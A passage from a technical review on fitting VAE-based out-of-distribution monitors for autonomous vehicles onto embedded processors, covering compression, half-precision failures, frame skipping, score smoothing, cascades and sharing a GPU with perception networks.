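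### Pruning and distilling a VAE

In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) tested quantization, pruning and distillation on a robot car with a Jetson Nano. They trained a β-VAE on images in low and medium light and measured how well it flagged bright ones. Before compression, the network had 17 million parameters and an AUROC of 0.852.

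Three ways of quantizing the monitor to 8 bits were compared. Static quantization uses a calibration set to fix the range of each layer's outputs beforehand. Dynamic quantization recalculates these ranges for each image. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so the weights can adapt to it.

| Method | Time per image | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 56.1 ms | 17.8 MB |
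| Quantization-aware training | 57.5 ms | 17.8 MB |
| Dynamic | 90.4 ms | 18.3 MB |

Dynamic quantization was much slower, probably because it had to compute the ranges at run time. It gave the lowest VAE loss of the three, but quantization-aware training gave the highest AUROC, slightly higher than the original network's.

Bansal and colleagues pruned the VAE by setting the smallest weights across the whole network to zero. Its loss stayed about the same until they had removed 60% of the weights, but AUROC dropped sharply beyond about 50%. Pruning individual weights makes the stored model smaller but rarely faster, because most processors still multiply by the zeros. NVIDIA's sparse mode, for example, can skip zeros only if they follow a fixed pattern.

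Distillation reduces the arithmetic on any processor. Bansal and colleagues trained one student network without one of the fully connected layers, leaving 7 million parameters (26.7 MB), and another without the last convolutional layer, leaving 400,000 (1.6 MB). The larger student detected novelty better, so the convolutional layer was probably worth keeping.

They then combined the methods in a search:

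1. Choose the precision for the target processor, 16-bit floating point for the GPU or 8-bit integers for the CPU.
2. Prune half the weights, find the layer with the most zeros, and remove that layer to make a student network.
3. Train the student and repeat the previous step until AUROC falls below the required level.
4. Take the last student that met the requirement and prune it as far as possible.

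The paper describes the last step as a binary search over the share of weights to remove. If removing 50% works but 75% fails, its rule tries 37.5% next. A normal binary search would try 62.5%, since 50% has already worked.

On the optical-flow detector, this search cut inference time by 20% on the Nano's GPU and 28% on its CPU, and kept AUROC within 5% of the original. The network chosen for further pruning had only two of the four convolutional layers. The saving is modest because the later layers work on small feature maps. Based on the published layer sizes, the two missing layers account for only about a fifth of the encoder's multiplications.

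The reported time saving for the β-VAE is 38%, with AUROC 1% below the original. The saving may not be relative to the original, because it matches the difference between dynamic and static quantization and the reported timings don't include the 32-bit network.

### Why a worse loss can leave detection unchanged

The loss measures how well the VAE fits ordinary images, while detection depends on the gap between the scores of ordinary and novel images. If compression raises both sets of scores by the same amount, their ranking and the AUROC do not change. Bansal and colleagues saw this with the flow detector, whose KL loss rose by similar amounts for dry and rainy scenes as they pruned it. Once about 90% of the weights were zero, the KL term collapsed for every image and AUROC fell sharply.

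The decoder adds to the mismatch between a VAE's loss and a latent novelty score. Much of the loss comes from reconstruction, but the score never uses the reconstructed image, so a blurrier reconstruction may not matter.

A better reconstruction can also come with worse detection. Govorkova, Puljak and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders on FPGAs for real-time, unsupervised new physics detection at 40 MHz*, warn that quantization-aware training can give unstable results for this reason. They propose instead training the small network to predict the original network's novelty score, or just whether that score would exceed the threshold, but leave both for later work.

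In *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained student models on ordinary particle collisions only to predict the score directly. For one kind of novel event, a student with one layer reached an AUROC of 0.847, and one with two layers only 0.645. In a second test, the smallest student did much worse than the original on one kind of event and better on another. This difference did not show in the results for all events combined.

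An engineer can't choose a compressed monitor by its loss alone. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their search for a compressed monitor needs novel samples at design time, although the detector trains only on ordinary ones. This weakens the case for a monitor meant to catch unexpected inputs. If the search uses only rain and snow, it might remove weights that the monitor needs to detect fog. Keeping some kinds of novelty out of the search and testing on them afterwards would reveal some of these failures.

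### Half precision on the Jetson AGX Orin

Half-precision numbers are a safer choice than 8-bit integers for many networks, because they are still floating-point numbers and need no calibration set. They also saved a lot of time for PixOOD, the non-generative detector that de Martino and colleagues compiled for the Jetson AGX Orin:

| Longer side of image | 32-bit | 16-bit | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
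| 640 pixels | 25.6 ms | 13.3 ms | 1.9 times |
| 896 pixels | 71.0 ms | 28.2 ms | 2.5 times |

At 640 pixels, only the 16-bit version fits the 20 ms budget of the single-camera example. It also halves the energy per frame, from 0.89 to 0.44 J.

The first 16-bit version failed silently. PixOOD's encoder uses fused attention, which combines several steps of the attention calculation into one GPU operation. On the Orin, the compiled 16-bit operation became numerically unstable, and its output had a cosine similarity near zero with the correct one. The network could still produce a score map, but with meaningless scores. The same operation worked on a desktop RTX 4060, so a test there would not have revealed the fault. De Martino and colleagues fixed it by writing out the attention steps separately before compiling.

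The version with the newer DINOv3 encoder stayed in 32-bit because its encoding of patch positions was also unstable in 16-bit. The paper doesn't compare the AP of PixOOD in 16-bit and 32-bit, so we don't know how much the faster 16-bit version affects detection.

Cho and colleagues found a similar gap between simulation and hardware on Qualcomm accelerators. They exported their factory-inspection detector with 8-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate values, but the chip's compiler converted some of these values to 8 bits. The detector's attention layers had also inherited ranges that were typically 8.5 times too wide, which wasted most of the quantization steps. For the first attention block, a CPU simulation predicted an error of 0.9%, but the error on the accelerator was 3.5%. Giving the affected values their own range reduced the accelerator's error to 1.3% and recovered nearly all the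 lost detection performance. On one board, the corrected detector took 377 ms per image, compared with 364 ms before the correction and 798 ms at 16-bit precision.

*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes an 8-bit object detector that ran slower than the 32-bit version and found nothing, because every class score was zero. Such a failure is easier to spot in an object detector than in a novelty monitor. A monitor with the same fault would never raise an alarm, so it would appear to work perfectly on an ordinary drive.

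### Testing a converted monitor

These failures suggest a test procedure for the final program on the target computer:

1. Read the compiler's report and list the operations that will run on the CPU. Time the whole path from camera frame to alarm.
2. Run the original and converted networks on the same frames, both ordinary and novel. Compare their outputs layer by layer, and look for constant values, invalid numbers and values stuck at the end of their range.
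3. Set a new threshold from the converted monitor's scores on ordinary frames that played no part in training or calibration. Recompute any other reference scores that the detector uses.
4. Measure false alarms and missed detections at that threshold. Report rain, fog, darkness and small objects separately, and include kinds of novelty that played no part in choosing the compressed network.
5. Repeat the tests after every change to the network, compiler or driver.

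The comparison in the second step can also show how much rounding matters near the threshold. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a similar comparison for search models, with unlabelled inputs. For a novelty monitor, the engineer could find a limit that the score difference stays within for 99% of ordinary frames. If many frames score closer to the threshold than this limit, rounding could change many of the alarms. The limit holds only for frames like those tested, so novel frames need their own comparison.

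Setting the threshold requires data from a lot of driving. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a set of 10,000 independent frames contains about ten above the threshold, and that number typically varies by about a third by chance. With 100,000 frames, the variation falls to about 10%. Although that is less than an hour of video, the recordings should come from many separate drives because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

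## Checking every frame or only some frames

A monitor that is still too slow after compression can check one frame in every $k$, where $k$ is the sampling interval. This requires no change to the network. If one check takes time $c$, the average computing time per frame falls to $c/k$, but a new object can be in view for up to $k$ frame periods before the monitor processes an image of it.

### Delay and load

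If an alarm takes $m$ suspicious checks in a row, each with response time $R$, the longest detection time becomes

$$t_{\text{detect}} = mkT + R$$

At 30 frames per second, a monitor that checks every fifth frame ($k$ = 5) can take up to 167 ms to reach its first check, in which time a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 4.6 m. Checking fewer frames does not shorten the response time, which is 32 ms in the single-camera example, so detection takes up to 199 ms even if one suspicious check is enough to raise the alarm. That exceeds the 170 ms available in the stopping example, while $k$ = 4 just fits at 165 ms. If the alarm requires three suspicious checks, detection takes up to 532 ms at $k$ = 5, and only a monitor that checks every frame is fast enough.

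Checking fewer frames does not reduce the peak load either. At $k$ = 5, a 60 ms monitor averages 12 ms per frame, which is less than the 13.3 ms left after perception, but each check still takes 60 ms of processing. Even if the monitor could pause whenever perception needed the processor, a check would spread over five frame periods and finish 160 ms after its frame arrived. The longest detection time would then be 327 ms, during which the vehicle would travel 9.1 m.

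Skipping frames works better with several cameras, because the monitor can check a different camera in each frame period. At 30 frames per second, the 12 ms monitor is too slow to check all six cameras in every period, but it can check one per period and return to each after 200 ms. It could also check the front camera in every second period and rotate through the other five in the periods between, checking the front camera every 67 ms and each of the others every 333 ms.

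The average load may fall by less than the formula predicts. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes software that skips some runs of an object detector. Skipping 19.3% of frames cut the average time per frame by 13.7% on a Jetson AGX Orin and by 8.8% on an AGX Thor. The tracking code still ran on the skipped frames, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

### Catching a brief event

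If an event is visible for $n$ frames and each check catches it with probability $p$, the chance of at least one catch is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{n/k}$$

provided that the checks are independent and $k$ divides $n$. For an event visible for 10 frames and a 60% catch rate per check, the formula gives 84% at $k$ = 5. The last column shows what happens if the monitor needs three suspicious checks in a row:

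| Sampling interval | Checks in 10 frames | At least one catch | Three catches in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.99% | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 95% | 24% |
| 5 | 2 | 84% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 0% |

At $k$ = 5, the three-check rule cannot detect the event, which ends before the third check. An engineer who increases $k$ therefore has to revisit the alarm rule too.

Successive frames are nearly identical, so real checks are not independent. A monitor that misses a grey box on grey asphalt will probably miss it again 33 ms later. Suppose a monitor can never detect 30% of events and catches the others 86% of the time per check, so that its average catch rate per check is still 60%. Two checks then catch 69% of events and ten catch 70%. Correlation lowers the best catch rate that repeated checks can reach, but it also means skipping frames reduces the catch rate less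 than the table suggests.

Cai and Koutsoukos measured this correlation in the scores of their one-class network. In simulation at 20 frames per second, it fell below 0.1 only when the scores were more than nine frames (0.45 s) apart. In the Ford recordings, at 7 frames per second, they had to be more than six frames (0.86 s) apart. Checks at $k$ = 5 on a 30-frame-per-second camera are 0.17 s apart, so their scores would still be correlated.

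Object detectors' misses also persist across frames. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) reports more detection delays of over 100 frames than would occur if the chance of detection were the same in every frame. These delays typically involved blurred, heavily occluded or low-resolution objects, which stay hard to detect from one frame to the next.

Skipping frames also reduces false alarms. At $k$ = 5, the 108 false alarms an hour in the quantization example fall to about 22. The engineer can then lower the threshold until there are 108 an hour again, which recovers some of the lost detections.

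### Smoothing scores over time

A monitor can combine the scores from its checks instead of counting suspicious checks in a row. In the first of three steps in Cai and Koutsoukos's method, the monitor turns each novelty score into a conformal p-value, the share of ordinary calibration images that score at least as high. Ordinary frames should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while novel frames give values near 0.

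Second, it combines $N$ p-values into a martingale:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

The expected value of $M$ is 1 if the p-values are independent and evenly spread, and $M$ grows only if many of them are small. With $N$ = 10, one p-value of 0.01 among nine of 0.5 gives $M \approx 0.4$. Ten p-values of 0.01 give about 180 million. (A frame that scores above every calibration image has a p-value of 0, which makes $M$ infinite, so the code needs a small minimum value.)

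Third, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the evidence from successive checks:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln M_t - \delta)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $\delta$ pulls the sum back to zero during ordinary driving.

The VAE version computes its $N$ p-values from $N$ reconstructions of a single frame, so only the cumulative sum includes information from earlier frames. The one-class network gives one score per frame, so its martingale covers a sliding window of the last $N$ frames and needs no cumulative sum. Ramakrishna and colleagues use both a 20-frame window and a cumulative sum with their β-VAE.

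These results come from the simulated braking runs, at 20 frames per second. Every setting caught all 92 novel runs:

| Detector | Threshold | False alarms in 108 ordinary runs | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 samples | 42 | 2 | 17.9 frames (0.90 s) |
| VAE, 5 samples | 49 | 0 | 19.8 frames (0.99 s) |
| One-class, window of 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.1 frames (0.76 s) |
| One-class, window of 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) |
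| One-class, window of 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| One-class, window of 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) |
| One-class, window of 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

Part of each delay comes from the test itself, because the simulated rain built up over 3 to 5 s. Twenty frames after the rain passed the upper limit of the training range, it was only 2 to 10 points above that limit on a 100-point scale. A sudden change would probably trigger the alarm sooner.

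Checking only every $k$th frame makes the monitor's window cover more time. At 20 frames per second, a window of 20 checked frames spans 1 s if the monitor checks every frame, but 5 s at $k$ = 5. A car at 100 km/h travels 139 m in those 5 s. The cumulative sum also takes longer to trigger an alarm. With $\delta$ = 5 and $\tau$ = 49, a sudden novelty with $\ln M_t$ = 15 adds 10 per check and triggers the alarm on the fifth check, which takes 0.25 s if the monitor checks every frame and 1.25 s at $k$ = 5.

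One remedy is a shorter window, such as four checks instead of 20, but the five-frame window in the table gave a false alarm even at a threshold that made it the slowest detector. A sliding window also depends on a high frame rate. In their first paper, Cai and Koutsoukos explain that frames must arrive much faster than the scene changes, so that consecutive frames differ mainly by noise.

Tests on recordings with low frame rates give some idea of how checking only some frames delays alarms. In the Ford recordings, the VAE with five samples took an average of 11.3 frames to raise an alarm, or 1.6 s at 7 frames per second. On nuImages, a set of real street images recorded at 2 per second, the β-VAE that Ramakrishna and colleagues tested missed the first five of 70 novel images because its window had to fill up. Those five images cover 2.5 s, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 69 m.

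### Detectors that need consecutive frames

Some monitors can't simply skip frames because each check uses several of them. The optical-flow VAE that Feng and colleagues designed needs six successive flow fields, which span 240 ms at 25 frames per second. The table compares it with the single-field version they made for the Raspberry Pi. Both learned from nuScenes, and both thresholds again catch 95% of novel items:

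| Novelty | F1, six fields | F1, one field | Precision, six fields | Precision, one field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain added to nuScenes | 0.831 | 0.698 | 0.738 | 0.554 |
| Rain added to Synthia | 0.959 | 0.706 | 0.949 | 0.561 |
| Simulated rain, Synthia | 0.976 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 0.411 |
| Hazardous motion, Synthia | 0.864 | 0.537 | 0.792 | 0.372 |

For hazardous motion, the share of false alarms rises from 21% to 63%. At 50 km/h, a single flow field covers only 0.56 m of travel, compared with 3.3 m for six, so it contains little information about how a movement develops.

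Keeping all six fields limits the saving from skipped checks. At $k$ = 5 the monitor still computes a flow field for every frame, so its average time on the workstation falls only from 7.6 to 4.5 ms, a 41% saving instead of 80%. From $k$ = 6 upwards, successive checks share no flow fields, so the monitor can skip some frames completely. However, if it computes all six fields at the time of the check, each check takes 26.3 ms, about twice the 13.3 ms budget.

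Computing the flow between frames that are five apart would avoid the extra work but change the input. Objects would move about five times as far between images, making them harder to match, and the encoder would need retraining because it would receive values unlike its training data. The one-field version is easier to run at intervals because it needs only two adjacent frames per check.

### Matching the interval to the novelty

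The delay formula also gives the largest interval that meets a deadline. If the monitor has time $U$ from the moment a novelty becomes detectable, then

$$k \le \frac{U-R}{mT}$$

The table uses three checks per alarm, a response time of 32 ms and 30 frames per second. The times for debris come from the stopping example. The others are rough assumptions, including a deer that crosses a 3.5 m lane at 10 m/s:

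| Novelty | How long it lasts | Time for detection | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or heavy rain building up | Minutes to hours | 10 s | 99 |
| Mud on the lens | Until someone cleans it | 1 s | 9 |
| Debris, detectable from 80 m | 2.9 s until the car reaches it | 0.89 s | 8 |
| Debris, detectable from 70 m | 2.5 s | 0.53 s | 5 |
| Debris, detectable from 60 m | 2.2 s | 0.17 s | 1 |
| Deer crossing the lane | 0.35 s | 0.35 s | 3 |

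A long-lasting novelty may still need a quick alarm. Mud stays on the lens for hours, but it blocks the camera's view from the first frame.

How often the monitor must check for debris depends heavily on detection range. If it can detect debris from 70 m instead of 60 m, it can check every fifth frame instead of every frame. A larger input image could therefore help more than a higher checking rate, if the longer response time doesn't cancel out the gain.

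No single interval suits every row of the table. One solution is to run a whole-frame monitor for weather about once a second and a per-pixel monitor for obstacles on every frame. If each weather check takes 12 ms, that monitor would use 1.2% of the processor's time, but the schedule must still leave 12 ms free for each check.

### Measured accuracy at different intervals

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a generative novelty monitor's detection changes with $k$. The closest measurements are for object detection. Taherin and colleagues ran the detector YOLO26x on 200 dashcam clips and reused its last boxes on skipped frames. Average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, was 60.9% when the detector ran on every frame. It was 8.6 points lower at $k$ = 2, 16.7 lower at $k$ = 3 and 28.8 lower at $k$ = 5.

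These losses probably overstate what a novelty monitor would lose on a 30-frame-per-second camera. The clips had only 5 frames per second, so $k$ = 5 meant one check per second, equivalent to $k$ = 30 on the faster camera. Many of the errors may also come from old boxes that no longer matched moving objects. This problem would affect a per-pixel novelty map but not a whole-frame score, which contains no positions. *FrameHopper* (2022), also about object detection, takes the more optimistic view that skipping a few consecutive frames usually causes negligible error.

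An engineer can measure the effect of skipping frames on a particular monitor without rerunning it for each interval. The monitor scores every frame of some recorded drives once, and a script then keeps every $k$th score and applies the alarm rule to those. At $k$ = 5, the test should cover all five possible starting frames, because a brief event may fall between checks for some and not for others. The results should include the detection delay in seconds and the false alarms per hour.

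### Checking more often when something looks wrong

Adaptive schemes skip frames only while the scene looks ordinary. One simple trigger is the difference between successive images, but it works poorly in a car because the whole image changes as the camera moves. When Taherin and colleagues tried such a method on the dashcam clips, it skipped only 3.6% to 15.5% of frames.

Their own software predicts the position of each known object with a Kalman filter, which also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The detector runs again when the uncertainty gets too large. At the default setting, average precision rose by 0.8 points, mainly because the software also filled in objects that the detector briefly missed. This trigger is a poor fit for novelty detection because the monitor is meant to find new objects, which have no filter yet and so cannot prompt a check.

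A cascade instead runs a fast check on every frame and a slow one only on suspicious frames. If the fast check takes time $c_1$, the slow one takes $c_2$, and a share $f$ of frames goes on to the slow check, the average time per frame is $c_1 + f c_2$. With 2 ms, 10 ms and 5%, that is 2.5 ms. The share was higher on surveillance footage, where *Cerberus* (2025) reports that a CLIP-based filter discarded over half of the frames and kept more than 95% of the anomalies. Only about 5% of the frames were anomalies, so most of the frames it passed on were ordinary. If half the frames go on to the slow check, the average in the example rises to 7 ms.

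If the check that needs more compute runs only on frames flagged by the lighter check, it can't catch anything the lighter check misses. A latent score on a 29-pixel image may be a good trigger for a closer look at rain, but it would rarely trigger one for a box in the road.

A cascade can also use the same monitor throughout and vary only the interval. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) describes a cumulative sum called DE-CuSum that does this:

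$$W_t = \begin{cases} \min(W_{t-1}+\mu,\ 0) & \text{if } W_{t-1}<0 \quad \text{(skip frame } t\text{)}\\ \max(W_{t-1}+g_t,\ -h) & \text{if } W_{t-1}\ge 0 \quad \text{(check frame } t\text{)} \end{cases}$$

Here $g_t$ is the evidence from a check, which for a novelty monitor could be $\ln M_t-\delta$. An alarm follows when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold. With $\mu$ = 1 and $h$ = 4, a clearly ordinary frame lowers $W$ to −4, and the monitor skips four frames while $W$ climbs back to zero. A suspicious frame keeps $W$ above zero, so the monitor checks the next frame as well. The longest detection time for $m$ suspicious checks in a row is then

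$$t_{\text{detect}} = kT + (m-1)T + R$$

where $k$ is now the longest interval. With $k$ = 5 and three checks, this gives 265 ms instead of 532 ms. The monitor must be able to run on consecutive frames for a while, however, so the scheme saves energy and average load but does not help a monitor that fits only by skipping.

The theory behind such schemes is encouraging. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a related algorithm used less than half as many observations before the change as the original and kept the delay within 10% of the original's. It did much better than skipping observations on a fixed schedule. That result was for Gaussian observations. The basic theory also assumes that observations are independent, that their distribution after the change is known, and that the change persists. No novelty monitor could know that distribution in advance, but *Data-Efficient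 Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) relaxes this assumption. The other two remain a problem because video frames are not independent and some changes, such as a deer crossing the road, do not persist.

A computationally heavy second check may take longer than the car can safely wait. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deal with this in the planner. Their fast check uses a small language model to turn the current observation into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares it with embeddings from earlier ordinary operation. It runs 20 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin. If it raises an alarm, a large language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. The planner assumes a maximum wait for the answer and, until it arrives, allows only movements that leave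 the robot able to either continue or reach a safe state. Only the fast check then has to meet the detection deadline. They tested the system on drones and in simulated driving.

Any adaptive scheme also needs a maximum gap between checks, in case the trigger fails. Taherin and colleagues force the detector to run once a tracked object has gone 15 frames without a new detection, and at least every 30 frames while they are tracking anything. At 5 frames per second, those limits are 3 s and 6 s, which would be acceptable for gathering fog but far too long for debris.

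## Running the monitor and perception on one processor

The 13.3 ms budget in the single-camera example assumes that perception and the monitor run one after the other without slowing each other down. On a real vehicle computer they also compete for memory, bandwidth, CPU time and power, so each can take longer than it does alone.

### How two networks share a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU normally works for one program at a time, even if that program leaves much of the chip idle. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, explain that the GPU keeps a list of programs with work waiting and gives each a time slice in turn, 2 ms long in their example. Suppose perception needs 20 ms for a frame and the hypothetical monitor needs 12 ms. If switching between them takes no time, the schedule determines when each one finishes:

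| Schedule | Monitor finishes | Perception finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor first | 12 ms | 32 ms |
| Perception first | 32 ms | 20 ms |
| Alternating 2 ms slices | 22 ms | 32 ms |

Alternating between the monitor and perception is a poor choice here. Perception finishes at the same time as it would if the monitor ran first, but the monitor's result comes 10 ms later.

Running the monitor and the perception network at once could use idle parts of the chip. Bakita and Anderson found that the object detector YOLOv2 used on average only 40% of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) on a desktop RTX 2080 Ti. An SM is a group of cores with its own cache. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that a Jetson's GPU utilisation can read 100% while its SMs often run at 15–30% of their capacity, so an engineer can't tell from the utilisation reading whether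 a monitor would fit.

Networks that run side by side can still interfere with each other, because they share caches and main memory. The encoder layer that takes 7.5 microseconds to fetch its weights on the DRIVE AGX Thor would take 15 if perception were using half the memory bandwidth. According to Bakita and Anderson, two programs that share an SM can run up to 100 times slower.

Even a program that doesn't use the GPU can delay a network. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a drone whose vision network took 0.18 s per image on a Jetson Orin NX, and 0.21 s when the flight controller was competing for the same CPU. The same relative slowdown would increase the monitor's run time from 12 ms to 14 ms, which is over its time budget.

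### Emergency stops with a small robot car

*Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a β-VAE monitor could stop a Duckiebot, a small robot car used in Duckietown, before it hit an obstacle. The robot's Raspberry Pi 3B+ ran both the monitor's encoder and a lane follower based on classical image processing. Each run began with an obstacle in the lane 70 cm ahead.

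The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs, or 87.5%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 95%. In all five collisions, at least one image taken before the impact scored high enough, but the monitor finished calculating the score too late for the robot to stop.

The camera delivered 30 frames per second, while the monitor's median execution time was 542 ms. (The paper gives the unit as seconds, evidently by mistake.) The monitor always took the newest frame and skipped any others that had arrived while it was busy. If the robot came dangerously close to the obstacle just after the monitor had taken a frame, the monitor could not detect the danger until it had finished that frame and the next one. Before the worst collision, the last two checks took 1.20 and 1.33 s, so this delay could have reached 2.5 s.

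Yuhas and colleagues suspect the long checks occurred because the robot ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program gets the CPU. They didn't time the monitor without the lane follower, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from sharing the processor.

The stopping rate also depends on a very sensitive threshold. The threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores of ordinary images, so the monitor should flag about one ordinary frame in five. At the median speed, that is a false alarm about every 2.7 s. Two of the successful runs ended before the robot was close enough to the obstacle to need to stop.

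In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection on a Mobile Robot*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) then added a neural object detector, YOLOv7-tiny. Their robot had a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory and ran Linux modified for real-time work. An optical-flow VAE monitored for snow, which they simulated with falling confetti, while a lane follower steered. All three programs shared the CPU.

The monitor always responded within 800 ms and stopped the robot in time, and the lane follower met its deadlines. The object detector, which had averaged 163 ms when run alone, slowed down far more than the other two programs. Yuhas and Easwaran believe the CPU was almost fully occupied and the memory was full, so that Linux kept moving data out of memory and back. They did not measure this swapping directly.

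Even if the monitor always meets its 800 ms limit, that is slow for a car, which travels 22 m in that time at 100 km/h. The limit on the shared board was about 15 times the published average for this type of monitor running alone, which was about 53 ms. The robot could also share a processor more easily than a car could, because the program that slowed down most was its object detector, which only drew boxes on a display. A car would rely on that detector to find pedestrians.

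### Splitting the monitor into several processes

A multicore processor can run a monitor's stages as separate processes, but splitting the β-VAE that Yuhas and colleagues tested in 2022 slowed it and did not raise its throughput. The split version's response times varied most on the Raspberry Pi with an Edge TPU, probably because of the USB link between the two devices.

The optical-flow monitor seemed better suited to splitting because its two encoders don't depend on each other. But each board had only one accelerator, so the encoders could run in parallel only on the CPU, and even there splitting made little difference to throughput. The Raspberry Pi 4 processed more frames per second than the Jetson Nano, which Yuhas and colleagues attribute to the Nano's shortage of memory. Splitting probably made that shortage worse, because each process needs its own memory for software libraries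 and buffers.

A vehicle computer has far more memory, so splitting might work better there, but it would not shorten the chain of steps for one frame. The drone project in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* ran several copies of its network, each starting slightly after the last. This raised the target rate from 5.5 results per second with a single copy to 8.5, but the results were older on average and the copies nearly filled the GPU's memory and computing capacity.

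### Choosing both networks together

A monitor that detects novelty better can still make the vehicle less safe if it slows perception. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), Yuhas and Easwaran combined errors and missed deadlines into one measure of risk and searched for the pair of networks that minimised it.

The system brakes if YOLOv7-tiny finds a vehicle or pedestrian, or if a VAE monitor raises an alarm. The test used 100 clips of 500 frames, recorded in the CARLA simulator, with rain added digitally at ten strengths from 0 to 90%. Both networks were trained on images with at most 10% rain. Heavier rain counted as novel because YOLO's performance began to fall at that point.

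They then worked backwards from two failures, a method called fault tree analysis. A missed hazard requires both networks to fail. The monitor has to stay silent or finish late, and YOLO has to overlook the hazard or finish late too. For needless braking, one false detection by YOLO is enough, and so is any alarm from the monitor on a clear road. The risk is

$$\mathcal{R} = 3\,P_{\text{missed}} + 1\,P_{\text{needless}}$$

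where each $P$ is a share of all frames. The weight of 3 stands for a possible head-on collision and the weight of 1 for being hit from behind. For example, a monitor that cuts missed hazards from 12% of frames to 6% lowers the risk by 0.18, and is worth having only if it adds less than 18 percentage points of needless braking.

Both networks ran on the GPU of a Jetson Nano, which had to finish one before it could start the other. YOLO would have occupied the GPU for nearly the whole period, so the monitor always ran first. The search went as follows:

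1. Find the image size and threshold that minimise the risk for YOLO alone. The share of time it keeps the GPU busy becomes the limit for the combined system.
2. Choose an image size for each network, and either a latent or a reconstruction score for the monitor. Train both networks and measure their errors and missed deadlines.
3. Try all alarm thresholds on the stored scores, which requires no new training, and keep the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk.
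4. If the design exceeds the limit on GPU time, record a very high risk for it.
5. Fit a statistical model to the results so far, use it to pick the most promising untested design, and return to step 2.

This is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It suits the problem because every design requires training two networks. In repeated trials, it found the best known design within 30 rounds 75% of the time, sooner than a grid search did.

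| System | Risk | YOLO image | Monitor image | GPU busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO alone, 4 frames per second | 0.634 | 192×192 | – | 92.5% |
| YOLO and monitor, 3 per second | 0.274 | 384×384 | 16×16 | 66.5% |
| YOLO and monitor, 4 per second | 0.210 | 160×160 | 64×64 | 92.3% |
| YOLO and monitor, 5 per second | No design met the limits | – | – | – |

At 4 frames per second, adding the monitor lowered the risk by 0.423, a relative reduction of 67%, without using more GPU time. The 42.3% reduction reported in the paper is the absolute difference.

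YOLO's input image shrank from 192 to 160 pixels on each side to make room for the monitor. Its detection threshold also fell from 0.20 to 0.14, presumably because objects in the smaller image produced weaker detections. Adding a monitor to the best standalone YOLO would not have produced this design. The latent monitor beat the reconstruction monitor in every experiment because the reconstruction monitor had to run a decoder, which caused too many missed deadlines.

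The design chosen for 4 frames per second could also run at 3, with more time to spare, so the best risk at 3 should be about as low as the 0.210 found at 4. The search gave 0.274, which suggests that these figures are noisy. Differences of this size probably mean little, but the drop from 0.634 is much larger.

### How far the risk figures apply to a car

Part of the drop may come from a difference between the two formulas. The printed formula for YOLO alone counts every late result as a missed hazard, even on an empty road, while the one for YOLO with the monitor counts a late result only if a hazard is present. If the calculation followed both formulas as printed, every 1% of frames that were late on a clear road added 0.03 to the risk for YOLO alone but not to the risk for the combined system.

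The combined system also brakes far too often for normal use. Yuhas and Easwaran say that needless braking accounts for most of the remaining risk of 0.210, so it must affect at least 10.5% of frames, or one every 2.4 s on average at 4 frames per second. Many of these alarms may be correct detections of rain when nothing is in the way, which the model counts as needless braking.

A car could respond to rain by slowing down, but the model allows only full braking or no action. A milder response would have a lower severity, which could make a more sensitive monitor better than the one the search found.

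The risk figures also depend on how often it rains. Eight of the ten rain levels count as novel, so if the test frames followed the same mix, 80% of them were unfamiliar to both networks. Real roads are dry much more often, so the monitor would have fewer of YOLO's errors to catch. According to the paper, its risk figures hold only if the test data contain the same mix of unusual cases as real driving.

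The designers also picked the latent variable that responded best to rain and then tested the monitor on rain. The result doesn't show that a 64×64 monitor would react to fog, let alone to a mattress in the lane.

Finally, the model treats successive frames as independent, although rain and missed objects both persist from frame to frame. If needless braking affects 10% of frames, the model assigns the same risk whether the car jolts every few seconds or stops once and stays there until the shower passes. The paper names this as a limitation too. Estimating the risk of a whole drive would require analysing complete events, such as one shower or one pedestrian crossing the road.

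The case for choosing the two networks together still holds, but the sizes in the table apply to one hobby board in simulated rain. At that board's checking rate, a car at 100 km/h would travel 6.9 m between checks. An engineer should repeat the search on the vehicle's own computer.

### Giving one program priority

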